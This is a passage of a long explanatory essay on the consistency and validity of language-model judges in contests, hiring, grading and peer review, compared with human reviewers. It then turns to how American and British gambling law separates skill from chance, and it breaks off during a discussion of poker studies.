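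TrustJudge made the judges far more coherent and slightly more accurate. For Llama 3.1 70B, violations in groups of five fell from 15.2% to 4.4%, while agreement with the checked labels rose from 80.4% to 81.6%. For GPT-4o, violations fell from 24.3% to 6.0% and agreement rose from 78.7% to 81.5%. Even those gains in agreement may come partly from the scoring, which counts a tie as wrong whenever the label has a winner, so breaking such ties at random would also have raised agreement. Most of the incoherence that TrustJudge removed was evidently not causing the wrong verdicts.

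### Varying the law and the sympathy separately

The most direct way to test whether verdicts depend on skill is to vary merit and an irrelevant feature independently. For example, two imaginary judges might assess essays that are either sound or flawed and either short or padded.

| Essay | Passed by judge X | Passed by judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and padded | 85% | 90% |
| Sound and short | 80% | 30% |
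| Flawed and padded | 20% | 70% |
| Flawed and short | 15% | 10% |

If the sound essays in a contest are all long and the flawed ones all short, only the first and last rows occur. Judge Y then looks slightly better, because it passes 90% of the sound essays and 10% of the flawed ones. Adding the middle rows is enough to separate the judges. On average, soundness raises the chance of passing by 65 points with judge X and by 20 with judge Y, while padding raises it by 5 points with judge X and by 60 with judge Y. Measuring agreement with human labels on the original pool could not have shown this difference.

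Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, used this design on GPT-4o. They repeated an experiment by other researchers in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in a war-crimes case. The versions of the case varied in whether they presented the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had shown a similar pattern, but the judges had responded more to sympathy than to precedent.

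If merit in an appeal means the strength of the legal argument, GPT-4o met both conditions for a skill-responsive decision better than the judges did. But the result covers only one case and one irrelevant feature, sympathy, and a model that ignores sympathy may still respond to the length of a brief. The human sample is also small, with 31 judges for four versions of the case.

A second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, compared how GPT-5 and 61 federal judges decided an injured passenger's claim after a car accident. It varied the sympathy for the parties, the place of the accident, and whether the law was a rule or a standard, according to the legal blog Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* A rule might require the court to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard might call for the law of the state most closely connected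 with the case. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made legal or factual mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a 2026 lecture by Posner. But a standard leaves room for discretion, so some of the judges' departures from the expected answer may have been defensible.

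Posner is not persuaded that the models are better judges. In the lecture, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them on the bench. His objection is about what counts as merit. If a good decision includes mercy towards a sympathetic defendant, then sympathy is relevant and GPT-4o failed to account for it. Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the first experiment, adds that telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy made no difference, because it mentioned the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

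Other instructions can change the standard a model applies. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the legal rules when told to decide by justice, while the human participants balanced the two. Such models suit an organiser who can state exactly what a contest rewards better than one who expects the judge to weigh several things sensibly without being told how. This sensitivity to instructions also helps to explain why models that played jurors with assigned ideologies could respond to a defendant's background while GPT-4o, in the role of an appeal judge, ignored sympathy.

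### How consistent are people?

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent a sample of submitted papers to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%, so kappa is about 0.34. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%.

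The 23% may slightly understate how often the committees disagreed, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate rises to 27%. However, many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases where a committee had marked its decision as one that could go the other way, the rate fell to 16%. Agreement was lowest on the top papers. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

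Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 data to find out where the disagreement came from. They split each reviewer's score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of paper $i$'s score that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is reviewer $j$'s general severity or generosity, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s particular opinion of paper $i$. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After the organisers corrected for severity, half of the variation in a typical score therefore came from opinion that other reviewers did not share.

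In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein named such differences. Level noise is variation in how severe people are overall, like $b_j$. Pattern noise is variation in how they respond to particular cases, and occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments from day to day. Pattern noise and occasion noise cannot be told apart in the NeurIPS data, because nobody reviewed the same paper twice. A language model's call noise resembles occasion noise, while the 133-point drop between two versions of Claude Sonnet was mostly a difference in level.

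The book's best-known example is an audit at an insurance company, where several underwriters independently set a premium for the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. Nobody had noticed, presumably because only one underwriter normally prices each case. An applicant whose CV is judged by a single model call is in the same position as the insurer's customers.

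The closest equivalent of a second NeurIPS committee is a different judge. In Zhang and Yang's study of research proposals, switching between versions changed 37% to 59% of the top selection, a range that includes the NeurIPS figure of 50.6%. Each of the three models kept more than half of its top selection on a rerun, more than the NeurIPS committees did, but a rerun is more like asking the same committee again. The conference also accepted a smaller share of its entries, which makes agreement harder, so these figures give neither side a clear advantage.

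Greater consistency would not necessarily have made the conference's decisions better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references. They also compared the scores of 414 accepted papers with their citation counts seven years later and found no significant correlation. For rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but poor at recognising good ones. Citations measure influence, which is only part of quality, and accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation. Still, the process seems to have separated weak papers from the rest better than it ranked the strong ones.

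### Does a model only need to beat the human it replaces?

Given this record, it may seem unfair to demand more of a model than of a person. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law article, describes writers who think language models are already "good enough" for judges to consider using to interpret legal texts. If an employer's alternative is a tired recruiter who spends half a minute on each CV, a mediocre model could be better for the applicants too.

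The argument is sound only if the comparison covers validity as well as consistency. Katz and Zamir found far less noise in the models than in people, but a hash function would have even less, and its outputs would not be valid judgments. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports only a weak to moderate correlation between models' interpretations of legal language and human judgments, and large changes in the models' answers when the format of the question changed.

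Accuracy comparisons also need care. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used human judges' average sentence as its benchmark, and every model came closer to that average than the judges did. Suppose four judges sentence the same offender to 2, 4, 6 and 8 years. The average is 5, and the judges miss it by 2 years on average. A model that gives 6 years misses it by 1. The model is less erratic than the judges, but if all four share a bias against a certain type of offender, the benchmark contains that bias, and a model that reproduces it will score well.

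Random and consistent errors also respond differently to extra effort. For repeated judgments of one entry, the average squared error is

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation around it. Suppose that on a plainly written essay, human readers have a bias of 1 point and noise of 4, while a model has a bias of 4 and noise of 1. Both have an error of 17. If the organiser averages four independent readers, the human error falls to 5. Averaging four calls lowers the model's error only to 16.25. So a model that matches one human reader may be much worse than a small panel, and an organiser who replaces a panel has to beat the panel.

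Even if a model were clearly more consistent than people, that would show only which process to prefer. If a human panel would change half its winners on a second attempt and a model would change 40%, the organiser has a reason to use the model, but a losing finalist still has a reason to complain about luck. Posner raises a different concern about evenly balanced cases, and would rather have a human flip the coin than a language model, because people can then argue about the result. That is a reason to want someone accountable for close decisions, even if the model's coin were at least as fair.

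## Close calls, cut-offs and contests with one winner

Whether call noise changes a decision depends on the margin, which is the distance in merit between two entries or between an entry and the cut-off. Yagubyan's judges were perfectly consistent on some tasks and close to random on the worst one. The models and settings were the same throughout, so most of that difference must have come from the pairs of answers.

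### The margin between two entries

Suppose a judge scores two entries separately. The better one deserves $d$ more points, and each score contains independent call noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gap between the two scores is then $d$ on average. Its variance is the sum of the two noise variances, $2\sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The better entry wins whenever the gap comes out above zero, which happens with probability

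$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point $x$ standard deviations above its average.

| Margin | Better entry wins | Rerun changes the winner | Calls per entry needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of σ | 64% | 46% | 22 |
| σ | 76% | 36% | 6 |
| Twice σ | 92% | 14% | 2 |
| Three times σ | 98% | 3% | 1 |

Scores from Yagubyan's judges had noise of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. If one answer deserves an 8.0 and another a 9.2, a judge with that much noise ranks the better one first 92% of the time. If they deserve 8.0 and 8.3, it does so only 64% of the time, and scoring both again would reverse the result almost half the time. Averaging $n$ calls divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so halving the margin requires four times as many calls for the same accuracy. If the margin were 0.06 points, a tenth of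 the noise, the organiser would need more than 500 calls per entry to rank the two reliably.

The formula treats the judge's average score as the entry's merit, so it leaves out any stable preferences the judge may have.

Tests on CVs show how much the margin matters. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, started with CVs that exactly met the requirements in a job description. They removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, so that one CV in each pair was better by one, two or three qualifications. Nine models either chose a CV or declined to choose. The ranges below cover two sets of CVs, one written by Claude and one by Gemini.

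| Model | Better by one qualification | Better by two | Better by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |

The models picked the weaker CV in close pairs less often than these figures suggest. For most models, over 80% of the misses were refusals to choose, and for GPT-5 the share was 90%. GPT-5 therefore probably picked the weaker CV in only 1% or 2% of the closest pairs. An employer filling the last place on a shortlist may forbid refusals, and the model would then have to choose between candidates it could hardly tell apart. Real CVs are also harder to compare. On anonymised CVs from an online forum, the share of correct choices was 9 points lower on average.

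### Order effects between paired CVs

When a judge compares two CVs directly, an order effect works like a bonus of $b$ points for the CV in one position. If the better CV leads by a margin of $d$ points, it wins with probability $\Phi((d+b)/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$ in the favoured position and $\Phi((d-b)/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$ in the other. When $d$ and $b$ both equal $\sigma$, those probabilities are 92% and 50%. When $d = \sigma$ and $b = 2\sigma$, they are 98% and 24%, so the weaker CV usually wins if it is in the favoured position.

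*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) reports the largest of the hiring experiments, in which 22 models made 30,690 choices between two CVs written for the same profession, across 70 professions. The models chose the CV listed first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured the first position. A given CV's chance of winning was therefore 27 percentage points higher on average when it was listed first than when it was listed second, so swapping the order would change the winner in at least 27% of pairs. The CVs were closely matched, so the share would be smaller in an ordinary pool of applicants, but Rozado points out that finalists for a job are often closely matched too.

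The favoured position varies between models. Rozado's models were mostly from 2024 and early 2025. Roy and colleagues tested four more recent open models on pairs in which one CV had more of the relevant qualifications, and all four chose the stronger CV more often when it was listed second. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it 58% more often in that position, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. With both models, the stronger CV won less than half the time when it was listed first. Because the judges could also call a tie, this doesn't quite show that the weaker CV was then more likely to win, as Roy and colleagues conclude. When the models ranked four CVs, they were most likely to put the strongest at the top if it was listed last.

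The favoured position may depend on the quality of the candidates. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that three small, older models tended to favour the first of two strong CVs but the second of two weak ones. An organiser therefore cannot measure the position bonus once and subtract it from every comparison.

Yin and colleagues also ask whether order only breaks ties or can overturn a real preference. In their example, a judge values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. At temperature zero, whichever option comes first wins, so the judge looks indifferent. With added noise, B wins 62.5% of the time across both orders, revealing the judge's slight preference for B. They found such hidden preferences in real comparisons. In one case, a model chose one CV 1.5 times as often as the other at temperature 1, but at temperature zero the order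 decided the result, so the candidate it preferred could lose.

Newer models may be less sensitive to order, at least when they can declare ties. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applications, credit and emergency care to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When ranking four candidates of varying quality, the models placed the first-listed candidate 0.11 positions higher on average, about the same as one candidate in nine moving up one place. They tied every set of candidates whose files were identical apart from a name or a minor detail such as a hobby. Rewording the instruction in two ways did not detectably change how the models treated applicants from different racial groups. Ties alone can't explain the small order effect, because Roy and colleagues also allowed them in their paired comparisons.

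The presentation of a CV can also affect the decision. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) changed the wording, structure and polish of CVs but kept each candidate's qualifications the same. The open models they tested made unstable decisions under these changes, even when they were good at identifying stronger candidates.

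### Pass marks

Comparing an entry with a pass mark involves only one noisy score. An entry at a distance $d$ from the line falls on the wrong side with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, which is 2% when $d = 2\sigma$, 16% when $d = \sigma$ and 31% when $d = \sigma/2$. If an entry is exactly on the line, whether it passes depends only on noise.

The number of people affected depends on how many are near the pass mark. If applicants are evenly spaced there, the expected number on the wrong side is about 0.8 times the noise σ times the number of applicants per point. With σ at 3 points and ten applicants per point, about 24 applicants would get the wrong result. Moving the pass mark to where there are only two applicants per point would reduce this to about five, without any improvement in the judge.

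*Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes an automatic grader for programming notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. Its developers had four OpenAI models each grade the same 23 students' homework five times. GPT-4.1 gave 15 of the students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than 1 point. GPT-5 gave only 3 students the same total every time, and one student's total varied by 5 points. The developers advise against grading with models that do not support a low temperature without further stability checks and human review. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are now old, but several of the newest models do not support a low temperature.

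Other graders are much steadier. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had Claude Opus 4.6 grade handwritten university exams, then grade 15 of them again a week later. The intraclass correlation was 0.96, which is excellent by the usual standards. Noise made up 4% of the variance, and σ was a fifth of the spread in marks. But if the marks follow a bell curve and the pass mark is at the average, about 9% of students would pass one grading and fail the other. If only the lowest tenth fail, that figure would be roughly 4%. These estimates are rough because only 15 papers were graded twice. AlGhamdi concludes that the system can help an instructor with objective and short questions but should not replace the instructor's judgment in boundary cases.

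The noise was also small in *Explain Your Code* (2026), a study of an AI examiner that questions students about their own programs. Regrading 49 fixed transcripts, with both of the system's grading agents free to vary, gave a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A student whose grade averages one point above the pass mark would fail on 22% of gradings, compared with 1% for a student three points above it. These percentages reflect only variation in the grading. *Explain Your Code* notes that the result could vary more in a second examination, which would bring different questions and answers.

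Disagreement with human markers may be a bigger problem than variation between runs, even when that variation is large. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 60 physics essays marks out of 20, six times each at temperature zero. Only about 10% of the marks were identical across runs. The model's rankings of the essays still had a correlation of about 0.85 with each other, but only about 0.1 with the human ranking. On structured questions, its marks hardly changed between runs.

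A judge that is consistently too harsh lowers every mark, so entries that should pass end up closer to the cut-off or below it. Sunkavalli compared 12 judges and found that their average severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, though their marks all had similar correlations with the human marks. In the worst case, the share of false fails at a pass mark was 56%. Adjusting the judge's marks using a sample of human-marked essays reduced this to 10%.

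No single pass mark works for every model, either. The cut-offs that Roy and colleagues fitted to the models' own answers ranged from 53 to 73. The shortlist-or-reject answers were also much less sensitive than the scores. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still answered "shortlist" every time. If the employer had used scores with a cut-off of 60, the weakened CV would have averaged half a point too low, and the result would probably have varied from call to call.

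### One winner from a large field

Noise matters more in a contest with many entrants and one prize, because the best entries tend to be closer together when there are more of them. Suppose that merit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best entry then leads the second best by an average of 5.4 points among 10 entries, 3.6 among 100 and 2.9 among 1,000. If call noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, leads of those sizes give the best entry a 78%, 69% and 66% chance of outscoring the runner-up.

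The best entry also has to outscore every rival, and any of them could get a lucky score. If the best entry is ahead of each rival by σ, it wins 76% of the time against one rival, 34% against nine and 8% against 99. That 8% is still eight times its chance in a random draw, so merit does affect the result. But in the other 92% of contests, the prize would go to an entry that the judge rates lower on average.

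The economist Robert Frank makes the same point about careers in *Success and Luck*. He uses a simulation in which skill contributes 98% of each contestant's score and luck the other 2%. The most skilled contestant won 22% of the time among 1,000 contestants and 6% of the time among 100,000, according to InvestmentNews' *Here's how much luck really plays a part in your wealth*. Frank concludes, as quoted by Commonweal, that in the most competitive contests "talent and effort alone are rarely enough to ensure victory".

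The exact percentages depend on how skill and luck vary between contestants. If both can take any value from 0 to 100 with equal probability, the most skilled contestant wins with a probability of roughly

$$P \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2k}}, \qquad k = \frac{0.02\,N}{0.98}$$

where $N$ is the number of contestants and $k$ is approximately how many of them are close enough to the top for luck to carry them past the leader. There are about 20 such rivals among 1,000 contestants and about 2,000 among 100,000. The formula gives 28% and 3%, compared with the reported 22% and 6%, so it supports the direction of Frank's result but not the exact figures.

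Skill that is evenly distributed up to a maximum also puts unusually many contestants near the top. If skill and luck instead follow bell curves of equal width, a few contestants stand out, and 2% luck rarely changes the winner. The most skilled contestant wins about 96% of the time among 1,000 contestants and 95% among 100,000. Frank's simulation is therefore most relevant when the leading entries are close together. That may be common with model judges, because their scales have a maximum and they sometimes give many entries the same high score. Their call noise can also be much larger than 2%.

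Peer review has many winners, but its most selective choices raise the same problem. Two human committees at NeurIPS agreed on very few of the papers they picked for special presentation. The closest evidence for models is Zhang and Yang's study, which used research proposals rather than finished papers and did not test the strongest models available. Their estimates imply that rerunning the same version would replace about 4% of the top selection for Gemma, 25% for Qwen and 45% for Mistral.

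Requiring an entry to satisfy every criterion can create close calls even when each judgment is fairly reliable. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on open research problems, grades submissions this way and warns that one changed rating can alter the overall result. If a submission deserves to pass ten criteria, and the judge correctly passes it on each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it passes all ten only about 82% of the time.

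### Predicting which verdicts need review

When there is a pass mark, the organiser can use the scores to decide which entries to review. If applicants are evenly spaced near the pass mark and the organiser has measured σ by repeating some calls, reviewing every score within one σ of the mark would cover about 79% of the wrong results caused by call noise. Reviewing those within two σ would cover 98%. This review does not protect against a judge that is too harsh or favours the wrong qualities, because those errors can put an entry far from the pass mark.

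A more ambitious method appeared in October 2026. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, calculate a risk score for each verdict by a panel of model judges, without needing to know the right answer. The score combines three warning signs:

- $U$ is high when the panel's estimated preference is close to 50–50.
- $C$ is high when individual judges are unsure or depart from what the other judges' answers would predict.
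- $S$ is high when swapping the order or changing the marking instructions shifts the panel's preference.

The method converts each sign to a value $z$ between 0 and 1, according to how high it is compared with other items, and combines them as

$$\text{risk} = 1 - \left[(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)\right]^{1/3}$$

One very high value is enough to raise the risk sharply. In one chatbot comparison, every judge on the panel chose the same answer, but the preference was extremely sensitive to order. The risk score was 0.967, and the verdict was wrong according to the human label. It would have ranked among the safest verdicts by vote count alone.

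Ba and colleagues tested the score on five benchmarks covering chatbot answers, factual errors, multiple-choice questions and instruction following. On average, keeping only the 80% of verdicts with the lowest risk raised accuracy by 4.6 points, and keeping only the lowest-risk half raised it by 12.2 points. However, 14.7% of the verdicts in that half were wrong.

These averages allow a rough test of using the score to choose which verdicts people should review. Out of 1,000 majority verdicts, about 269 would be wrong. The riskier 500 would contain about 196 of those errors, compared with 135 in a random half. If people reviewed the riskier half and got 90% of those cases right, total errors would fall from 269 to about 124. If they got only 60% right, there would be no improvement. Human reviewers often disagree on borderline cases, so 60% is plausible.

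A simpler score gives most of the same benefit. When verdicts are ranked only by how close the panel's average probability is to 50–50, the safer half has an error rate of 17.4%, compared with 14.7% for the full method. An organiser could start with the simple version if the judges report probabilities as well as verdicts. The full method is more expensive, and for two of the benchmarks it used 30 judgments per item, from five judges under six combinations of order and instructions.

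Neither score measures merit. If every judge on the panel likes ornate writing under every order and instruction, a bad verdict in favour of an ornate essay will appear low-risk. The benchmarks also did not include job applications or student essays, so an employer or school would need to check a sample of low-risk verdicts before relying on them. In a contest with one winner, the leading entries may be so close that a risk score adds little, since it would probably flag most comparisons among them. The organiser might as well plan from the start for people to judge the finalists.

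## How gambling law separates skill from chance

Since at least the nineteenth century, American courts have been deciding how much luck a contest may contain. In general, an arrangement is an illegal lottery if people pay to take part, they can win a prize, and chance determines who wins it. An arrangement that lacks any one of these elements, such as a prize draw with free entry or a tournament with no prize, is usually legal.

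Payment and prize are rarely in dispute, according to *Better Good Than Lucky* (2024), a student law review article that argues for treating poker as a game of skill. Kinnaird (2023), in *Reconsidering The Legal Definition of Gambling*, mentions exceptions involving free entry and video games that sell random virtual items. But most contests with an entry fee and a cash prize plainly have both elements, so the case depends on the third element, chance, which is harder to settle because almost every contest involves some. The Illinois Supreme Court noted in *Dew-Becker v. Wu* (2020) that even chess can depend on who draws white or whether a player is ill.

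### Four tests for chance

Suppose 64 people pay $10 each to enter a Scrabble tournament, and the winner gets $500. The players draw their letters at random, but a large vocabulary and good planning usually beat a lucky draw.

Most American courts would apply the dominant-factor test, under which a contest is gambling if chance outweighs skill in deciding the result. The Scrabble tournament would probably pass. Alaska's Supreme Court has spelled out the test's requirements. Players must have a real opportunity to use skill and enough information to do so. They must also generally possess the skill and know the standard, and skill must control the final result, not just one part of the scheme.

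Under the stricter material-element test, a contest is gambling if its result depends to a material degree on chance, even if skill matters more. The test sets no percentage at which chance becomes material. Missouri's courts use it, and a court there could well decide that the draw of letters is a material element in Scrabble. In 1982, a New Jersey court applied the test and held that backgammon was gambling because of the dice.

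Texas courts have read the law as prohibiting any element of chance, so the random letters would be enough to make the tournament gambling. A chess tournament might also count as gambling if the organisers drew lots for the white pieces.

Kinnaird wants to replace all this with a gambling-instinct test, which some courts used in the first half of the twentieth century. In 1927, for instance, Wisconsin's Supreme Court objected to a machine because it kept players hoping that the next play would bring a reward. Kinnaird reduces the old cases to two conditions. There must be a contract whose payout depends on an uncertain event, and the prospect of a disproportionately large return must have induced the person to pay. The Scrabble tournament meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on why people enter. Someone who pays $10 mainly for a chance at $500 may be gambling, while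 someone who enters for a day of competitive Scrabble is not.

This test is attractive because it focuses on the harm gambling laws are meant to prevent. Kinnaird argues that the dominant-factor test can miss that harm, since some people make a living from poker and sports betting, which suggests both involve a lot of skill. But motives are hard to prove and differ between entrants. Kinnaird accepts that the old test was too subjective and hopes research on gambling behaviour can make it less so.

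### Britain's question about the skill requirement

Under section 14 of Britain's Gambling Act 2005, a paid arrangement is a lottery if it allocates prizes by a process that relies wholly on chance, or by a series of processes of which the first relies wholly on chance. This test does not depend on whether skill or chance matters more. The Act deals with betting and gaming separately. An organiser could try to escape the lottery definition by adding a trivial question, so section 14(5) disregards a requirement of skill, judgment or knowledge if nobody could reasonably expect it to prevent either a significant proportion of participants from receiving a prize or a significant proportion of those who wish to take part from doing so.

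Suppose 1,000 people pay £2 each to answer a question, and the organiser draws one winner from the correct answers. If the question is so easy that the organiser can expect 990 correct answers, the arrangement is a lottery. If the organiser can expect only 400, the question eliminates most participants and the arrangement is probably not a lottery, even though a random draw picks the winner. An American court that followed Alaska's conditions would probably call the second arrangement a lottery too, because skill controls only the first part of the scheme.

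A skill requirement counts if it has either of the two effects. A question that every entrant answers correctly could still be enough if it deters many other people from entering. The section does not define what proportion is "significant", so the British test also has a vague threshold.

### A lost bet on basketball

*Dew-Becker v. Wu* arose from one evening of fantasy basketball. In April 2016, Colin Dew-Becker and Andrew Wu each paid $109 to compete against each other on the website FanDuel. They each chose nine professional players, who earned points for their performance in real games. Wu won by 221.1 points to 96.3 and received $200, and FanDuel kept the other $18. Dew-Becker sued Wu for the lost money under an Illinois law that lets people who lose $50 or more gambling recover it from the winner.

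Two lower courts ruled against Dew-Becker because the bet had gone through a website. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected that reason but upheld the result five to one, holding that the contest was not gambling. Illinois exempts the contestants in a genuine contest of skill, but the court had never said how to identify one. It chose the dominant-factor test over the any-chance test, which it called "essentially no test at all", and the material-element test, which it found too dependent on a judge's own view of what is material.

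The majority relied on three peer-reviewed studies of fantasy sports to decide whether skill dominated. It gave the most weight to *Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018), quoting the paper's conclusion that skill is "always the dominant factor" in fantasy basketball.

Justice Karmeier dissented for two reasons. The first was that neither side had submitted the studies, so nobody had been able to cross-examine the researchers. This procedural objection is serious, especially as FanDuel had supplied the data for Getty and colleagues' study and paid for part of it. According to Nautilus' *Are Fantasy Sports Really Gambling*, FanDuel had also asked one of the researchers, Anette Hosoi, for the analysis. Getty and colleagues state that the company had no editorial control.

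Karmeier's second reason was that the majority had misunderstood the test. In Karmeier's view, skill dominates only if contestants can use it to overcome chance. Runners who lose time can speed up, but people who bet on the race can do nothing once it starts. Once fantasy players have chosen their teams, they are in the same position as the bettors. Karmeier added that counting percentages would also make poker legal in Illinois, which the legislature could not have intended.

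Lack of control after the choice is not enough by itself to make a contest one of chance. An archer has no control over the arrow after releasing it, and an entrant in an essay contest has no control over the judging after submitting the essay. Karmeier could reply that an arrow's flight follows mainly from the archer's own action, whereas a fantasy score depends on what nine other people do. That difference is real, but no statistical study can settle whether it should matter in law.

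In New York, the choice of test changed whether fantasy sports counted as games of chance. In 2020, a lower appeals court accepted that skill affects fantasy sports but still classified them as games of chance under the material-element test. In 2022, the state's highest court applied the dominant-factor test and upheld the law that permits them. Three of its seven judges dissented, writing that "[e]veryone knows that sports betting is gambling" (quoted in New York Appellate Digest, 2022).

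### Oregon's separate rule for future events

In November 2025, Oregon's Attorney General reached the opposite conclusion about fantasy sports without measuring skill. The state lottery had asked whether several kinds of online betting were gambling. Oregon's definition of gambling covers staking something of value on a "contest of chance" or on a future event with an uncertain outcome that the bettor cannot control or influence. A contest of chance is one that depends on chance to a material degree, even if skill is also a factor.

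The opinion, published by the Oregon Department of Justice (2025), places fantasy sports in the second category because customers stake money on athletes' performance, which they cannot influence. Under this part of the definition, it makes no difference how much they know about the sport. The opinion cites the minutes of a 1970 meeting at which the law's drafters gave football games, horse races and the number of stocks traded in a day as examples of events in this category. All of these count, although a customer might be able to predict football games with some success and the number of stocks traded hardly at all.

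This is close to Karmeier's reasoning, but it depends on the wording of a statute. An Attorney General's opinion is also not a court ruling, so Oregon's judges could still read the definition differently. Still, an organiser who relied only on Illinois law might spend a lot of money proving that a contest rewards skill, then find the proof irrelevant in Oregon.

### How researchers measure skill in a game

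Where the amount of skill does matter, researchers mostly look at results. Getty and colleagues used four questions proposed by the economists Levitt, Miles and Rosenfield. Do players have different expected winnings? Do known facts about the players help predict who will win? Do the players' choices affect their results? Do players who do well in one period also do well in the next? If the answer to all four is no, the game is pure chance. A yes to any of them shows that skill plays some part, but not that it dominates.

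Getty and colleagues answered all but the second question, using two seasons of FanDuel contests in basketball, baseball, American football and ice hockey. The least active players won 48% of the time and the most active won 61%. People tend to quit after a run of losses, which would make occasional players look worse than they were, so the researchers left out each player's last five games. The comparison doesn't show whether people improve with practice or better players play more.

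The researchers also compared real teams with random ones that cost about as much as the rules allowed. Real players beat the random teams 62% of the time in hockey and up to 95% in basketball, depending partly on how the random teams were generated. Choosing well clearly matters, but few paying entrants would choose at random.

For the last question, they compared each player's win rate in the first half of a season, $p$, with the rate in the second half, $q$, and calculated

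$$R^* = 1 - \frac{B}{A}, \qquad A = \text{average of } \frac{(p+q-1)^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad B = \text{average of } \frac{(q-p)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance that luck would produce in a player's win rate over half a season. $A$ is large if players' win rates are far from 50% over the whole season, and $B$ is large if the rates change between the two halves. In a game of pure luck, $A$ and $B$ are equal on average and $R^*$ is about 0. If some players keep winning and others keep losing, $B$ is small compared with $A$ and $R^*$ approaches 1.

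The result depends heavily on $n$, the number of games each person plays. Suppose half the players win 60% of their games in the long run and the other half win 40%. The researchers' formula for the expected value of $R^*$ then simplifies to about $n/(n+24)$. That gives 0.29 for 10 games, 0.5 for 24 and 0.81 for 100, even though the game and the players' ability stay the same.

In the FanDuel data, $R^*$ reached one half after about 5 games in basketball, 20 in baseball, 25 in American football and 40 in hockey, whereas Dew-Becker and Wu played one game. The claim that skill "always" dominates in basketball comes from a different calculation, which compares the win rates with those of coin-flippers and those in a game of pure skill, where every win rate from 0 to 100% is equally common. Win rates can vary more than coin-flipping would produce even if luck decides most individual contests.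 The study is therefore good evidence that fantasy basketball rewards skill over a season, but much weaker evidence about the one-evening contest the court had to classify.

### Poker over ten hands and ten thousand

Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder studied 456 million records from a year of online poker in *Beyond Chance?* (2015). Each record gives one player's result in one hand, which runs from one shuffle to the next. They ranked everyone who played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, using a measure that accounts for the number of hands and how much a player's winnings varied. Of the top tenth who were still playing in the next six months, 20.7% finished in the top tenth again and 5.4% fell to the bottom tenth. In a game of pure chance, both figures would be about 10%.

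To find out when skill dominates, they needed a definition. They supposed that skill determines the winner with probability $\pi$ and that otherwise each player has an equal chance. The better player then wins with probability

$$P = \pi + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\pi)$$

Skill dominates when $\pi$ is above one half, which means the better player must win more than 75% of the time. The researchers took the best and worst 1% of players in the first period, drew random hands from their later records, and compared the two groups' total winnings.

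| Hands played | Better group ahead | Share due to skill ($\pi$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 6% |
| 100 | 57% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 42% |
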